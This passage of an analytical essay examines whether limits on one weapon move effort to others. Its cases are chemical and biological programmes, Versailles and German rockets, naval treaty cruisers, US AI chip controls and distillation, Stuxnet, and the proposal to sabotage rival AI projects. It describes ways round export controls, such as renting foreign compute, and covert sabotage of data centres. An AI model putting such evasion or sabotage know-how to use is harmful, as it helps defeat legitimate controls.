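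The second problem undermines the finding about nuclear-armed states. A model of this kind drops a country once it has acquired the type of weapon being studied, because it can no longer start a programme to get one. In Horowitz and Narang's data, every nuclear power already had chemical weapons when it got the bomb, and five of the nine already had biological weapons. That left very few nuclear powers that could start either kind of programme, and none did. When a group has no starts, the model estimates a ratio close to zero, however small the group is. Poor Toulabi calls this survivorship bias. Most of these states kept their chemical weapons for many years after they acquired nuclear ones, which does not suggest that they had lost interest.

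He then ran the same test with his own data. The table gives the results of the basic models, which include only the three types of weapon. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5 per cent level.

| If a state | its chance of starting to pursue | Horowitz and Narang, as published | With the data printed in their article | With Poor Toulabi's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | 8.0* | 5.7* | 3.1 |
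| Pursues nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | 2.3* | 1.6 | 2.6* |
| Possesses nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Near 0* | Near 0* | 2.4 |
| Possesses nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Near 0* | Near 0* | 0.8 |
| Pursues chemical weapons | Nuclear weapons | 19.9* | 20.1* | 6.0* |
| Pursues chemical weapons | Biological weapons | 14.7* | 81.9* | 67.0* |
| Pursues biological weapons | Chemical weapons | 7.3* | 13.3* | 87.5* |

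The effect of possessing nuclear weapons disappears, and with it the best statistical evidence that they substitute for chemical and biological weapons. This part of Poor Toulabi's criticism is convincing, although his own coding also has oddities. He records France as giving up chemical weapons in 1988 and then "pursuing" them until 1993, because it continued some research while it waited for a treaty. His data therefore include a nuclear power taking up chemical weapons in the year it was actually giving them up.

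His conclusion about nuclear pursuit goes too far. He writes that neither pursuing nor possessing nuclear weapons has a statistically significant effect on the pursuit of the other types. But in his basic model, states pursuing nuclear weapons are 2.6 times as likely to start a biological programme, a statistically significant result. The figure falls to 1.6 and loses significance only when he adds other factors such as national income, borders, alliances and treaty membership. Horowitz and Narang's published figures follow the same pattern, falling from 2.3 to 2.0, so the new data changed the findings on this link very little.

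Poor Toulabi shows that the data cannot establish a link from nuclear pursuit to chemical pursuit, but he does not show that the link is absent. The standard errors in his table imply a 95 per cent range of about 0.7 to 14 for the ratio. That range includes 1, which would mean no effect, but it also includes the ratio of 8 that Horowitz and Narang reported.

Neither study offers much evidence on whether poor states are especially drawn to these weapons. Poor Toulabi concludes that wealth makes no real difference because the ratios for national income are almost exactly 1. But those ratios appear to describe the effect of one extra dollar per person. A ratio of 1.0003 per dollar would round to 1.000, yet it would raise the chance by about a third for every extra thousand dollars. His list of countries is better evidence against the thesis, because it includes the United States, the Soviet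 Union, Britain, France and Canada.

### Six countries

The strongest link in the new results is between chemical and biological weapons. At a ratio of 67, the country in the invented example would have about a 50 per cent chance of starting a biological programme within ten years, instead of 1 per cent. The standard errors imply a range of about 32 to 140 for the ratio, and adding the other factors raises the estimate to 233. Since Horowitz and Narang's published figure was 15, the exact number depends on how researchers classify a few countries. The link is positive and large in every version.

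The test covers more than 7,000 observations, each one a country in a particular year, but Poor Toulabi's tables show only six countries that began pursuing biological weapons between 1946 and 2000.

| Country | Began pursuing biological weapons | Chemical programme at that point |
|---|---|---|
| France | 1948 | Already had weapons |
| Egypt | 1958 | Began the same year |
| North Korea | 1964 | Pursuing since 1961 |
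| Iraq | 1974, and again in 1985 | Pursuing since 1971, had weapons from 1983 |
| Rhodesia | 1976 | Began the same year |
| South Africa | 1981 | Began the same year |

He also lists Israel as having biological weapons from 1948, seven years before its chemical programme began. He could not determine China's status, so he used Horowitz and Narang's dates for China in his test.

All six countries had a chemical programme by the year they began work on biological weapons, which explains the high ratio. Nine other countries in his data had chemical programmes but no biological ones, including India, Iran, Libya, Syria and Yugoslavia.

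In three of the six cases the chemical programme did not come first, so it can hardly have caused the biological one. In Rhodesia and South Africa, the main cause of both programmes was the threat to the white-minority regimes, which wanted poisons for sabotage and for killing guerrillas and political opponents. Their agents contaminated food and clothing, often with ordinary farm and industrial chemicals. Each government ran what amounted to a single secret effort to poison people, so a dataset that divides this effort into a chemical and a biological programme will show the two going together.

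Iraq is a better example of spillover. Its second biological programme began in the mid-1980s inside the existing chemical project, which could provide staff, premises and secrecy, so this looks like a case of shared means. Iraq is also the one case in which officials described something close to a poor man's atomic bomb. They told UN inspectors that they wanted a biological deterrent as a "stopgap measure" because nuclear weapons would take so long. The biological programme was small, however, with around 100 employees, compared with 1,500 to 2,000 in the chemical programme and several thousand in the nuclear one. By the time Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, it was filling about 200 bombs and 25 missile warheads, but these were badly suited to spreading germs.

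Other common causes may be harder to see. The political scientist Taku Yukawa found that between 1945 and 2000, leaders who had studied in Western countries were generally less likely to pursue either nuclear weapons or chemical and biological ones. Poor Toulabi also compared combinations of circumstances that led states to start programmes, and found that unrest at home, often together with a threat from abroad, led some governments to pursue both chemical and biological weapons. In his statistical model, however, unrest is associated with fewer biological programmes, which suggests that there are too few cases to settle much.

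The statistical test also leaves out a country's rivals, so it can show that effort spreads between programmes within a country, but not that a race between countries spreads. Poor Toulabi's comparison of combinations does include adversaries. The adversaries that mattered usually had chemical or biological weapons, or stronger conventional forces. Nuclear-armed adversaries played a relatively small part.

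### The United States stops and the Soviet Union expands

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stock over the next few years. It kept its nuclear and chemical weapons, though it suspended production of new chemical ones. In 1972 governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making, acquiring and storing biological weapons. It took effect in 1975, with no inspectors to enforce it.

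The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly enlarged its biological weapons programme. At its peak it employed 65,000 people at dozens of sites, according to Poor Toulabi, compared with about 3,400 in the American programme during the Cold War. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet programme in 1992.

Few historical cases come closer to an experiment on whether one kind of weapon substitutes for another. Both countries had large nuclear and chemical arsenals, but within a few years of each other one gave up biological weapons and the other expanded its own.

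The American decision involved a substitution argument. Poor Toulabi reports that officials thought nuclear weapons were enough for strategic deterrence and for deterring a germ attack. But the United States had owned nuclear weapons for 24 years by then and had spent most of that time improving its biological ones. The Soviet Union, a nuclear power since 1949, reached the opposite conclusion. A nuclear arsenal made it easier for a government to give up germ weapons, but it was not enough of a reason to do so. Poor Toulabi points to public opinion and the prospect of an international ban as the other reasons for the American decision.

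Cross and Carus put more weight on usefulness. They argue that germs have proved poor weapons and that governments readily agree to give up weapons they consider nearly useless. This fits the United States, which gave up little that it expected to need, but it does not explain why the Soviet Union devoted tens of thousands of people to the same weapons. They treat the Soviet programme as an anomaly, and say that the Soviet armed forces may never have had a doctrine for using germs on the battlefield, since so little evidence of one survives. They think internal politics, bureaucracy and fear of enemies drove the few large military programmes.

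The American decision also qualifies the strong statistical link between chemical and biological weapons. The United States gave up biological weapons but kept chemical weapons until the 1990s, when a separate convention banned them. The hazard ratio of 67 concerns how states start programmes, so it does not imply that they will stop both together.

### Did restraint spread?

American restraint spread to one close partner, Canada, which ended its offensive biological research in 1969. Canada's work was closely tied to the American programme and partly depended on it, and officials worried about the association. Britain had stopped in the 1950s and France in 1967, largely because their budgets and military priorities had changed.

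American restraint did not spread to the Soviet Union, which would have had trouble confirming it because the United States continued defensive research that outsiders could not easily distinguish from work on weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior manager in the Soviet programme who emigrated in 1992, later wrote that he had believed in a secret American programme until he toured the American sites. If many of his superiors thought the same, the Soviet Union was still competing with an American weapons programme that no longer existed. But this belief would also have been convenient for leaders who wanted the Soviet programme for other reasons.

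The Soviet expansion did not restart the American biological weapons programme, even though Washington accused Moscow of violating the convention after a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials did not know how large the Soviet effort was. Cross and Carus report that a former head of the National Intelligence Council, which prepares joint assessments for the US government, called this the worst American intelligence failure of the Cold War. The largest biological programme in history therefore fails the test of whether a rival responds in kind. Secrecy kept the Soviet build-up from provoking a matching one, as well as keeping American restraint from reassuring Moscow.

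Other countries did not follow the American example quickly either. Cross and Carus count about two dozen biological programmes since 1900, and the number running at once peaked at ten in the late 1970s, just after the convention took effect. Poor Toulabi's dates give a lower, earlier peak of seven programmes in the mid-1960s, followed by a fall to four in 1973 and a rise to six by 1977, leaving out China. Both counts show that new programmes appeared after the ban. Iraq and South Africa had signed the convention before starting their programmes.

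In Poor Toulabi's model, members of the Biological Weapons Convention were about a fifth as likely as other states to start pursuing biological weapons. This probably overstates the treaty's effect, because governments that do not want a weapon are the most willing to ban it. The model also leaves out the most serious violation, the Soviet programme after 1972, because it counts only new starts and the Soviet Union had possessed biological weapons since 1935.

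The number of programmes did eventually fall as those in Rhodesia, South Africa and Iraq ended, but none of the three ended because a rival had stopped. Rhodesia and South Africa closed their programmes as white minority rule was ending, partly to keep them from the incoming governments. Iraq's ended under UN supervision after its defeat in 1991.

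## When limits on one weapon move effort to another

The Soviet Union responded to the ban on biological weapons by secretly breaking it. A government can also respond to a limit by moving its effort to something the limit leaves out, which is called displacement. Popular histories explain Germany's military rockets as displacement caused by the Treaty of Versailles. Similar claims link the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to a generation of large cruisers, and American export controls to some of China's advances in AI. In each case the limit was only one cause, and its importance varies a good deal between cases.

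### Versailles and the German rocket

Artillery caused about three-quarters of the deaths in the First World War, according to *The Destruction of Heavy Weaponry* from German History in Documents and Images. Germany finished the war with about 5,000 heavy guns. The Treaty of Versailles allowed the German army 204 light field guns and 84 light howitzers, and banned tanks and poison gas. It did not mention rockets, which had no military importance in 1919.

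Ten years later, Karl Becker, who ran the ballistics and munitions section of the German army's ordnance office, began to investigate rockets. According to Michael Neufeld's *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939–1943*, Becker wanted a short-range solid-fuel rocket to carry chemical weapons and a liquid-fuelled missile that would outdo any heavy gun in range and payload. He had worked on the Paris Gun, which fired about 320 shells into the French capital from 80 miles away in 1918 but had little military effect.

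The programme was tiny at first. Industry and the universities were not interested, so Becker's office gave small sums to amateur rocket clubs, including 5,000 marks in 1930. In mid-1932 one club launched a rocket for the army at Kummersdorf, a proving ground near Berlin. It climbed about 600 metres, veered off and crashed. Becker disliked the amateurs' publicity stunts, so he moved the work inside the army and brought in one of the club's members, a 20-year-old student named Wernher von Braun. Walter Dornberger recalls in *The German V-2* that the core group was four men, including himself, and that their first engine test destroyed the test stand. In 1936 Dornberger set the requirements for the rocket that became the V-2. It was to have twice the range of the Paris Gun and carry a hundred times the explosive. By 1943 almost 17,000 people worked at the rocket centre at Peenemünde, on the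 Baltic coast.

In PBS's *Lawrence Kaplan, Military Historian*, Kaplan gives the usual explanation that the Treaty of Versailles ruled out heavy artillery, so the German army looked for weapons the treaty allowed. Dornberger agreed, saying in 1962 that the Germans had wanted a superior weapon "not prohibited to them by the Treaty of Versailles".

Neufeld rejects this. In the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), he calls the treaty's omission of rockets "unimportant" and the story about it "entrenched mythology". Anatoly Zak, who writes about the history of spaceflight, gives a good reason to doubt the story. The army hid its rockets as carefully as it hid the weapons the treaty banned, so it is hard to see what it gained from working on a legal weapon.

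The rocket programme was probably illegal anyway. Article 168, reproduced in the State Department's *Chapter II.—Armament, munitions and material*, required Germany to close every unapproved establishment for the design of "any war material whatever", which plainly covers a secret weapons laboratory. Becker's short-range rocket was also meant to carry gas, which Article 171 prohibited along with equipment for using it. That choice of payload suggests he was not looking for a loophole.

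The dates do not fit the loophole story well either. The army waited a decade, then took up rockets just after stunts with rocket-powered cars had made them famous and the government had begun a secret rearmament programme. Rocket work expanded most after Hitler took power in 1933. He publicly repudiated the treaty's military limits in March 1935, and Peenemünde opened two years later. If the ban on heavy guns had kept the army working on rockets, money should have moved back to guns when the ban ended, but the army had both guns and rockets.

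The treaty still mattered indirectly. Neufeld says in the same interview that an army "greatly hampered" by Versailles took an interest in exotic technologies. The minutes of a December 1930 meeting show that Becker presented the rocket as a substitute for heavy artillery. Colonel Erich Karlewski, the head of weapons testing, replied that such an invention might bring Germany "rapid liberation", and warned that another country could get there first. The treaty had weakened the German army, and a weak army has more reason to gamble on an untried weapon, whether or not the weapon is legal.

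These minutes deserve more weight than Dornberger's recollection three decades later, because he was wrong about other things. For example, he said that Hitler saw no use for the rocket until 1943, but Neufeld found Dornberger's own note of an August 1941 meeting at which Hitler called it revolutionary.

The Treaty of Versailles can therefore help explain why a few officers were looking at rockets in 1930, but it explains very little about the later work at Peenemünde. By then Becker and Dornberger were telling their superiors, on thin evidence, that Germany must not fall behind other powers in a missile race, and they were asking for money from a regime that was rearming as fast as it could.

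### Cruisers built to the limit

The naval case is much better evidence that limits on one weapon move effort to another. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty to prevent a race in battleships. It allowed the British and American battle fleets 525,000 tons each and the Japanese 315,000, and set smaller totals for France and Italy. The table combines these limits with those given in a naval history at Kansas State University.

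| Type of ship | Largest new ship (tons) | Largest gun (inches) | Limit on the fleet's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships and battlecruisers | 35,000 | 16 | Yes |
| Aircraft carriers | 27,000 | 8 | Yes |
| Cruisers | 10,000 | 8 | None |

A cruiser is a warship, smaller and faster than a battleship, that scouts for the battle fleet and protects or attacks trade. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* reports that a navy could have as many cruisers as it liked. The limit on their size was also generous, partly because Britain wanted to keep a few of nearly 10,000 tons. Most cruisers of the time were far smaller and carried six-inch guns.

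Navies began building cruisers right up to the 10,000-ton limit, because a captain in a 7,000-ton ship might now meet a 10,000-ton one. By the time the naval treaties expired at the end of 1936, the five countries had built or begun 59 cruisers with guns of about eight inches: 18 American, 15 British and Australian, 12 Japanese, 7 French and 7 Italian.

The treaty was only part of the cause. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, Britain needed cruisers to police its empire and was aiming for 70 on Admiral Jellicoe's advice. Japan had designed the first of its new cruisers before the treaty. The limit influenced the size of the ships more than the wish to have them, and Britain would have preferred smaller ones because it could not afford 70 cruisers of 10,000 tons. The treaty also restricted fortified bases in the Pacific, which gave the US Navy its own reason to want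 large ships that could sail far without refuelling.

Nor did cruisers use up everything that the treaty saved. The United States gave up six unfinished battleships and four unfinished battlecruisers of about 43,000 tons each. Its 18 heavy cruisers came to about 180,000 tons:

180,000 ÷ (10 × 43,000) ≈ 42%

Even if the treaty led the Navy to build all of those cruisers, they replaced less than half of the abandoned tonnage, and the Navy built them over more than a decade. The true share could be higher, since Congress might never have paid to finish all ten big ships. Still, the comparison supports the claim by Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, that the treaty stopped the arms race and cut overall spending on warships.

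Britain tried to reduce the cruiser limits at Geneva in 1927 and failed. The Americans wanted a few big cruisers, and the British wanted many small ones. In London in 1930, the two countries and Japan compromised by dividing cruisers into two groups according to their guns and capping the total for each. Britain lowered its requirement from 70 ships to 50.

| Country | Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | Their total tonnage | Total tonnage of other cruisers |
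|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 180,000 | 143,500 |
| Britain | 15 | 146,800 | 192,200 |
| Japan | 12 | 108,400 | 100,450 |

The new treaty reduced the size of the guns on the second group but not the size of the ships, so Japan and the United States promptly shifted their effort to designing very large "light" cruisers, each with fifteen guns of about six inches. Japan replaced those guns with eight-inch ones after the treaties lapsed. A further treaty in 1936 limited new cruisers to 8,000 tons and 6.1-inch guns (Naval Gazing, 2019), but it had many escape clauses and Japan refused to sign it.

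Some of the later treaty changes did close a gap. The 1922 treaty counted only aircraft carriers of more than 10,000 tons, and Japan designed a carrier to stay under that threshold. The London treaty, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, also covers smaller carriers, limits their guns, and forbids fitting existing battleships with landing decks.

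### Chips, and ways around them

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes an uneven but steady expansion of these controls since then. The controls are meant to deny Chinese companies the computing power they need for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They explain some of Chinese developers' responses much better than others.

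The early controls produced something like the treaty cruiser. The United States had banned selling China chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, made the H800 for China, a version of its best chip that exchanged data at less than half the usual speed. Selling it was legal until the United States tightened the rule a year later.

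The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 of these chips to train a model that rivalled American ones at the end of 2024. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes software that let the chips keep calculating while they waited for data from one another, which was especially useful because the connections between them were slow. The controls are part of the reason DeepSeek wrote this software. But the model also needed less computation because it used only about a twentieth of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, for each piece of text. Google had developed the basic method years before the controls, and any company that pays for its own computing has a reason to use it.

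China's effort to make its own chips is older still. Its government set up a national chip fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and Huawei released a chip for training AI in 2019. The fund's third round, in 2024, came to 344 billion yuan. The controls probably helped Chinese chipmakers most by bringing them customers, since Chinese AI companies had preferred to buy from Nvidia. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips that Washington was again willing to sell. As with the German rocket, the effort did not move back when the limit was relaxed. The American controls on chipmaking machines work against this shift by making the domestic substitute harder to build.

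Renting chips abroad is the most direct case of displacement. The controls governed where a chip went, so a Chinese company could use Nvidia chips in another country's data centre without importing any. Some companies would have rented abroad anyway to serve foreign customers, but the import ban made renting far more attractive. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule should ensure that nobody gets round the restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

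Under the rule, a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they are for a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2022, scores about 15,800, so:

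12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The rule counts data centres together if they are linked to work as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting chips between buildings. It also adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips sent there could travel on to China. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster considers the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all foreign computing.

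### The quarrel over distillation

A company with too few chips can also learn from someone else's model. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This still takes computing power, but the developer avoids much of the expense of discovering how to produce good answers.

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, accused six Chinese companies of siphoning American frontier models. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and says the campaigns began in late 2024. Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies as saying the companies did this "at an industrial scale".

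China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation the next day. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, that the ministry called the accusation groundless. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It said the United States wants a monopoly over computing power and is trying to suppress competitors. It promised countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to act against Chinese companies.

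The ministry is right that distillation is common, and it is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Sources disagree about how much it has helped Chinese developers. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington regards it as the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Each side has a motive for its view, since an American official would rather blame copying than admit that the chip controls had failed to hold China back, and Chinese developers want credit for their own engineering. Distillation is cheap enough to appeal even to companies that can buy all the chips they want, so the controls probably increased its use without being the reason for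 it.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not their use through websites and apps, and that it exempts technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft may be retaliation, since it came five weeks after the ministry threatened countermeasures, or it may be modelled on the American system, which it resembles. Apart from this resemblance, the timing is the only evidence for either explanation. Because the draft has so many exemptions, it gives foreigners little reason to look for a way round it.

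### Would a limit on AI push rivals into other fields?

Nobody has yet imposed a general limit on AI. The closest measures are the chip controls and the American order of June 2026 that took two models off the market for less than three weeks. If history is a guide, a general limit would mostly move effort to close substitutes. Rockets did the work of long-range guns, large cruisers did some of the work of battleships, and rented chips replaced imported ones. A cap on the computing power a developer may use to train a model would probably lead first to more efficient training, more distillation and more use of computing that doesn't count toward the cap.

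Effort is less certain to move into cyber operations or biology, because a limit on one weapon tends to push effort towards substitutes. If AI makes another weapon more valuable, a limit on AI makes that weapon less valuable. But the limit may also free people and money to develop it. In the earlier invented example, technology B cost 5 and was worth 2 on its own, plus 4 more to a state that had A. If a limit on A reduced the 4 to 1, B would be worth only 3, and the state would not start it. If engineers who could no longer work on A then brought the cost of B down to 2, the state would start it. An AI engineer can move into cyber operations more easily than into growing microbes, so this risk is greater in cyber.

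Limiting the size of each item but not the total encourages rivals to build many items just below the limit, as they did with cruisers. Capping only the size of individual training runs could have the same result. Narrow wording is also risky, but even wording as broad as Article 168's doesn't work if nobody enforces it.

It also matters whether a country agreed to the limit or had it imposed. The naval powers had agreed to their limits and could see that their rivals were bound too, so they had some reason to go back and repair them. The Allies imposed the Versailles limits on Germany, and the United States imposed the chip controls on China. A government under an imposed limit still has strong reason to compete, and nobody has promised it anything in return for stopping.

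Vaynman and Volpe's theory seemed to imply that effort would move towards things that are hard to observe. Cruisers are a clear exception, because they are as easy to recognise as battleships. The chip controls fit the theory better. Customs officers can inspect a shipment of chips, but a company that rents computing through a subsidiary, or sends a model millions of questions from many accounts, looks much like any other customer. Such gaps take longer to find and close. The US government took four years to write a rule against renting, even though data centre owners knew who their customers were.

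## Sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme and the growth of its cyber forces

A government that cannot get a rival to accept limits on a programme can try to damage the programme instead. From about 2007 the United States and Israel used malicious software, later named Stuxnet, to break equipment in an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. By 2012 Iranian hackers were disrupting American banks and destroying data at the world's largest oil company.

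The dispute over Iran's nuclear programme may have helped to start a race in cyber capabilities, although it was not itself a race. The United States already had nuclear weapons, Israel almost certainly did, and both wanted to keep Iran from getting them. Iran said it was enriching uranium for peaceful purposes.

### The damage at Natanz

The plant is at Natanz, in central Iran. Its centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the type of uranium that reactors and bombs use. Stuxnet made some of them fail and hid the cause from the operators. The Intercept (2021) dates its effects there to between 2007 and 2010. Security researchers found the software in 2010, and in June 2012 the journalist David Sanger revealed the details of Olympic Games, the joint operation behind it. Neither government has officially acknowledged the operation.

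The best evidence of the damage comes from UN inspectors, who counted the centrifuges every few months. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) concludes from their reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 machines in late 2009 or early 2010, when it had at most 8,692.

Iranian centrifuges also broke without sabotage. The United States Institute of Peace's *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks* puts the usual failure rate at about 10 per cent a year, which for a plant of this size is about 870 machines a year, or roughly 220 in three months. Most of the 1,000 seem to have failed within about three months, more than four times the usual rate. A batch of badly made parts might explain the losses, but those machines would probably have failed sooner. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted in November 2010 that software had caused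 problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

Estimates of the delay vary much more. Anderson and Sadjadpour (2018), in *Iran's Cyber Threat*, put it at more than a year. Sanger reported that the Obama administration internally estimated 18 months to two years, though it was judging its own operation.

Sceptics judge Stuxnet by Iran's output of enriched uranium rather than by the damage to its centrifuges. Output rose during the months when the centrifuges were breaking, and Jones (2011), in *What Cyber Attack?*, found it holding steady a year later. The Cato Institute reports that the stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, considers the evidence of damage circumstantial and thinks Stuxnet may have left Iran better off.

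The two sides are partly measuring different things. In February 2011, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Albright and colleagues concluded that Stuxnet had delayed the plant's expansion but not the build-up of enriched uranium. So it is believable that the attack set back the number of centrifuges by a year, even though a delay that long is hard to find in the amount of uranium they enriched. Rebecca Slayton, in a brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, judges that the attack probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran.

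### Iran's response

In November 2010, a few months after researchers found Stuxnet, Iran set up a Cyber Defence Command under the joint staff of its armed forces. In 2012 its supreme leader created a council to direct internet policy. Spending is harder to trace. One American security specialist said in 2017 that Iran's cyber budget had grown twelvefold under President Hassan Rouhani, but Rouhani took office in August 2013, so that increase came well after Stuxnet. Published budgets also reveal little about what the Revolutionary Guards and the intelligence ministry spend on hacking.

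In August 2012 an attack destroyed data on about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. American intelligence blamed Iran, which has generally denied responsibility for such attacks.

The next month, a campaign to block the websites of American banks intensified. In March 2016 the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment of seven Iranians. Prosecutors alleged that the seven worked for two companies with ties to the Revolutionary Guards and had flooded the websites of 46 companies, mostly banks and other financial firms, with useless traffic on more than 176 days between late 2011 and mid-2013. According to prosecutors, the attacks were sporadic until September 2012 and then nearly weekly. They allegedly kept hundreds of thousands of customers from reaching their accounts online and cost the companies tens of millions of dollars. Prosecutors also alleged that one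 of the seven got into the control system of a small dam in Rye, New York.

### Did the sabotage cause the build-up?

In January 2013 General William Shelton, who oversaw the US Air Force's cyber operations, said publicly that the attack on Natanz had led Iran to build up its own cyber forces. The Pentagon wanted more money for cyber operations at the time.

Better evidence comes from *Iran- Current Topics, Interaction with GCHQ*, a secret set of talking points written in April 2013 for the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and later leaked by Edward Snowden. GCHQ is the NSA's British counterpart. The NSA told its director that intercepted communications showed that the bank attacks were retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector, and that senior Iranian officials knew about the attacks. It also credited Iran with "a clear ability to learn from the capabilities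 and actions of others".

In that last remark, the NSA was comparing the Aramco attack with one that had hit Iran's own oil industry in April 2012, not with Stuxnet. Both attacks destroyed data at an oil company, and they came only four months apart. Stuxnet broke machinery and was far more sophisticated than anything Iran did in those years. Anderson and Sadjadpour describe Iran's methods as relatively simple and its targets as poorly defended.

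The targets, an oil company and some banks, suggest that Iran may also have been retaliating for sanctions. The Washington Institute, an American research organisation, notes that new sanctions fell on Iran's oil and financial sectors from 2011, and treats the attacks on Saudi and American targets as retaliation for these as well as for Stuxnet. The NSA's phrase about the nuclear sector points more towards retaliation for sabotage, but it is vague enough to cover both.

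Iran had also begun building its cyber forces before it knew about Stuxnet. Anderson and Sadjadpour trace the first state-aligned hacking to 2007. After the disputed presidential election of June 2009, protesters used the internet to organise, and by December a group calling itself the Iranian Cyber Army had taken Twitter offline for several hours. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, first wrote that Iran accelerated its offensive work in 2009 and 2010 after falling victim to Stuxnet (FDD, 2018). It later wrote that Iran's capabilities were "born in reaction" to the protests (FDD, 2022). The later account fits the earliest dates better, because Iran can hardly have been responding in 2009 to software that nobody had yet identified.

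In *The Iranian Cyber Threat*, Freilich (2024) names both Stuxnet and the protests as the source of Iran's interest in cyber operations. In a chapter from INSS (2024), the Israeli institute behind the study, he calls Stuxnet a severe national shock, after which Iran rapidly built up its nascent capability. This seems about right, since the protests explain why Iran recruited hackers and why most of their victims have been Iranians at home and abroad, but not why Iran would wipe computers in Saudi Arabia.

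Other countries were expanding their cyber forces in the same years, whether or not they had suffered an attack like Stuxnet. Hackers linked to Russia disrupted Estonian websites in 2007, and the United States ordered the creation of its Cyber Command in June 2009. Iran would surely have had a cyber force by the mid-2010s even without Stuxnet. In *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine*, Buchanan (2017) disputes the political scientist Joshua Rovner's finding that Stuxnet caused little blowback, and points out that many governments announced cyber units in imitation of the United States. He also warns that so much of the activity is secret that it is hard to tell which actions are responses to others, a difficulty that applies to his own examples too.

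Anderson and Sadjadpour report that the cycle of disruptive attacks between Iran and the United States subsided after the nuclear agreement of 2015. This is some evidence that Iran's hackers were responding to the nuclear dispute, because an agreement about uranium should have made little difference if they had been following a general fashion for cyber forces. But the agreement also lifted many of the sanctions, so the decline can't be attributed specifically to reduced anger about sabotage rather than about sanctions. Attacks on Saudi Arabia, which was not a party to the agreement, resumed in November 2016.

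The United States reacted in turn, at least a little. In January 2013 the Washington Post reported that the Pentagon planned to enlarge Cyber Command from about 900 people to 4,900, and it mentioned the Aramco attack among the events behind the decision. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary quotes Sanger on "the striking acceleration" in the United States' and Iran's use of cyberweapons against each other. But China and Russia were much stronger opponents, and would probably have led to most of the American expansion even without Iran.

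### A motive and an example

Sabotage is a separate channel from the five described at the start, none of which quite fits this case. Computer attack was not a complement to Iran's centrifuges, and Iran was not reacting to an imagined enemy programme, since the attack on its own plant was evidence of a real one. The attack gave Iran a reason to want the same kind of weapon and showed that such a weapon worked. In the inequality from the first section, the motive raises the value of technology B to the victim, and the example lowers its cost by sparing the victim some of the work of finding out what is possible.

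Iran clearly wanted to retaliate for the sabotage of its nuclear programme, but there is weaker evidence that it used the sabotage as a model. It seems to have imitated the cruder attack on its oil industry instead.

The nuclear dispute gave both sides a reason to work on computer attack. The United States and Israel did so first, developing Stuxnet to slow Iran's nuclear programme without bombing it, and Iran followed.

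### Sabotage between AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence and become able to dominate it. A threatened state would sabotage the rival's project, first by covertly spoiling the training of its models and, as a last resort, by physically destroying its data centres. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, the paper recommends that governments agree on steps of escalation, let each other see into their data centres and build those centres far from cities.

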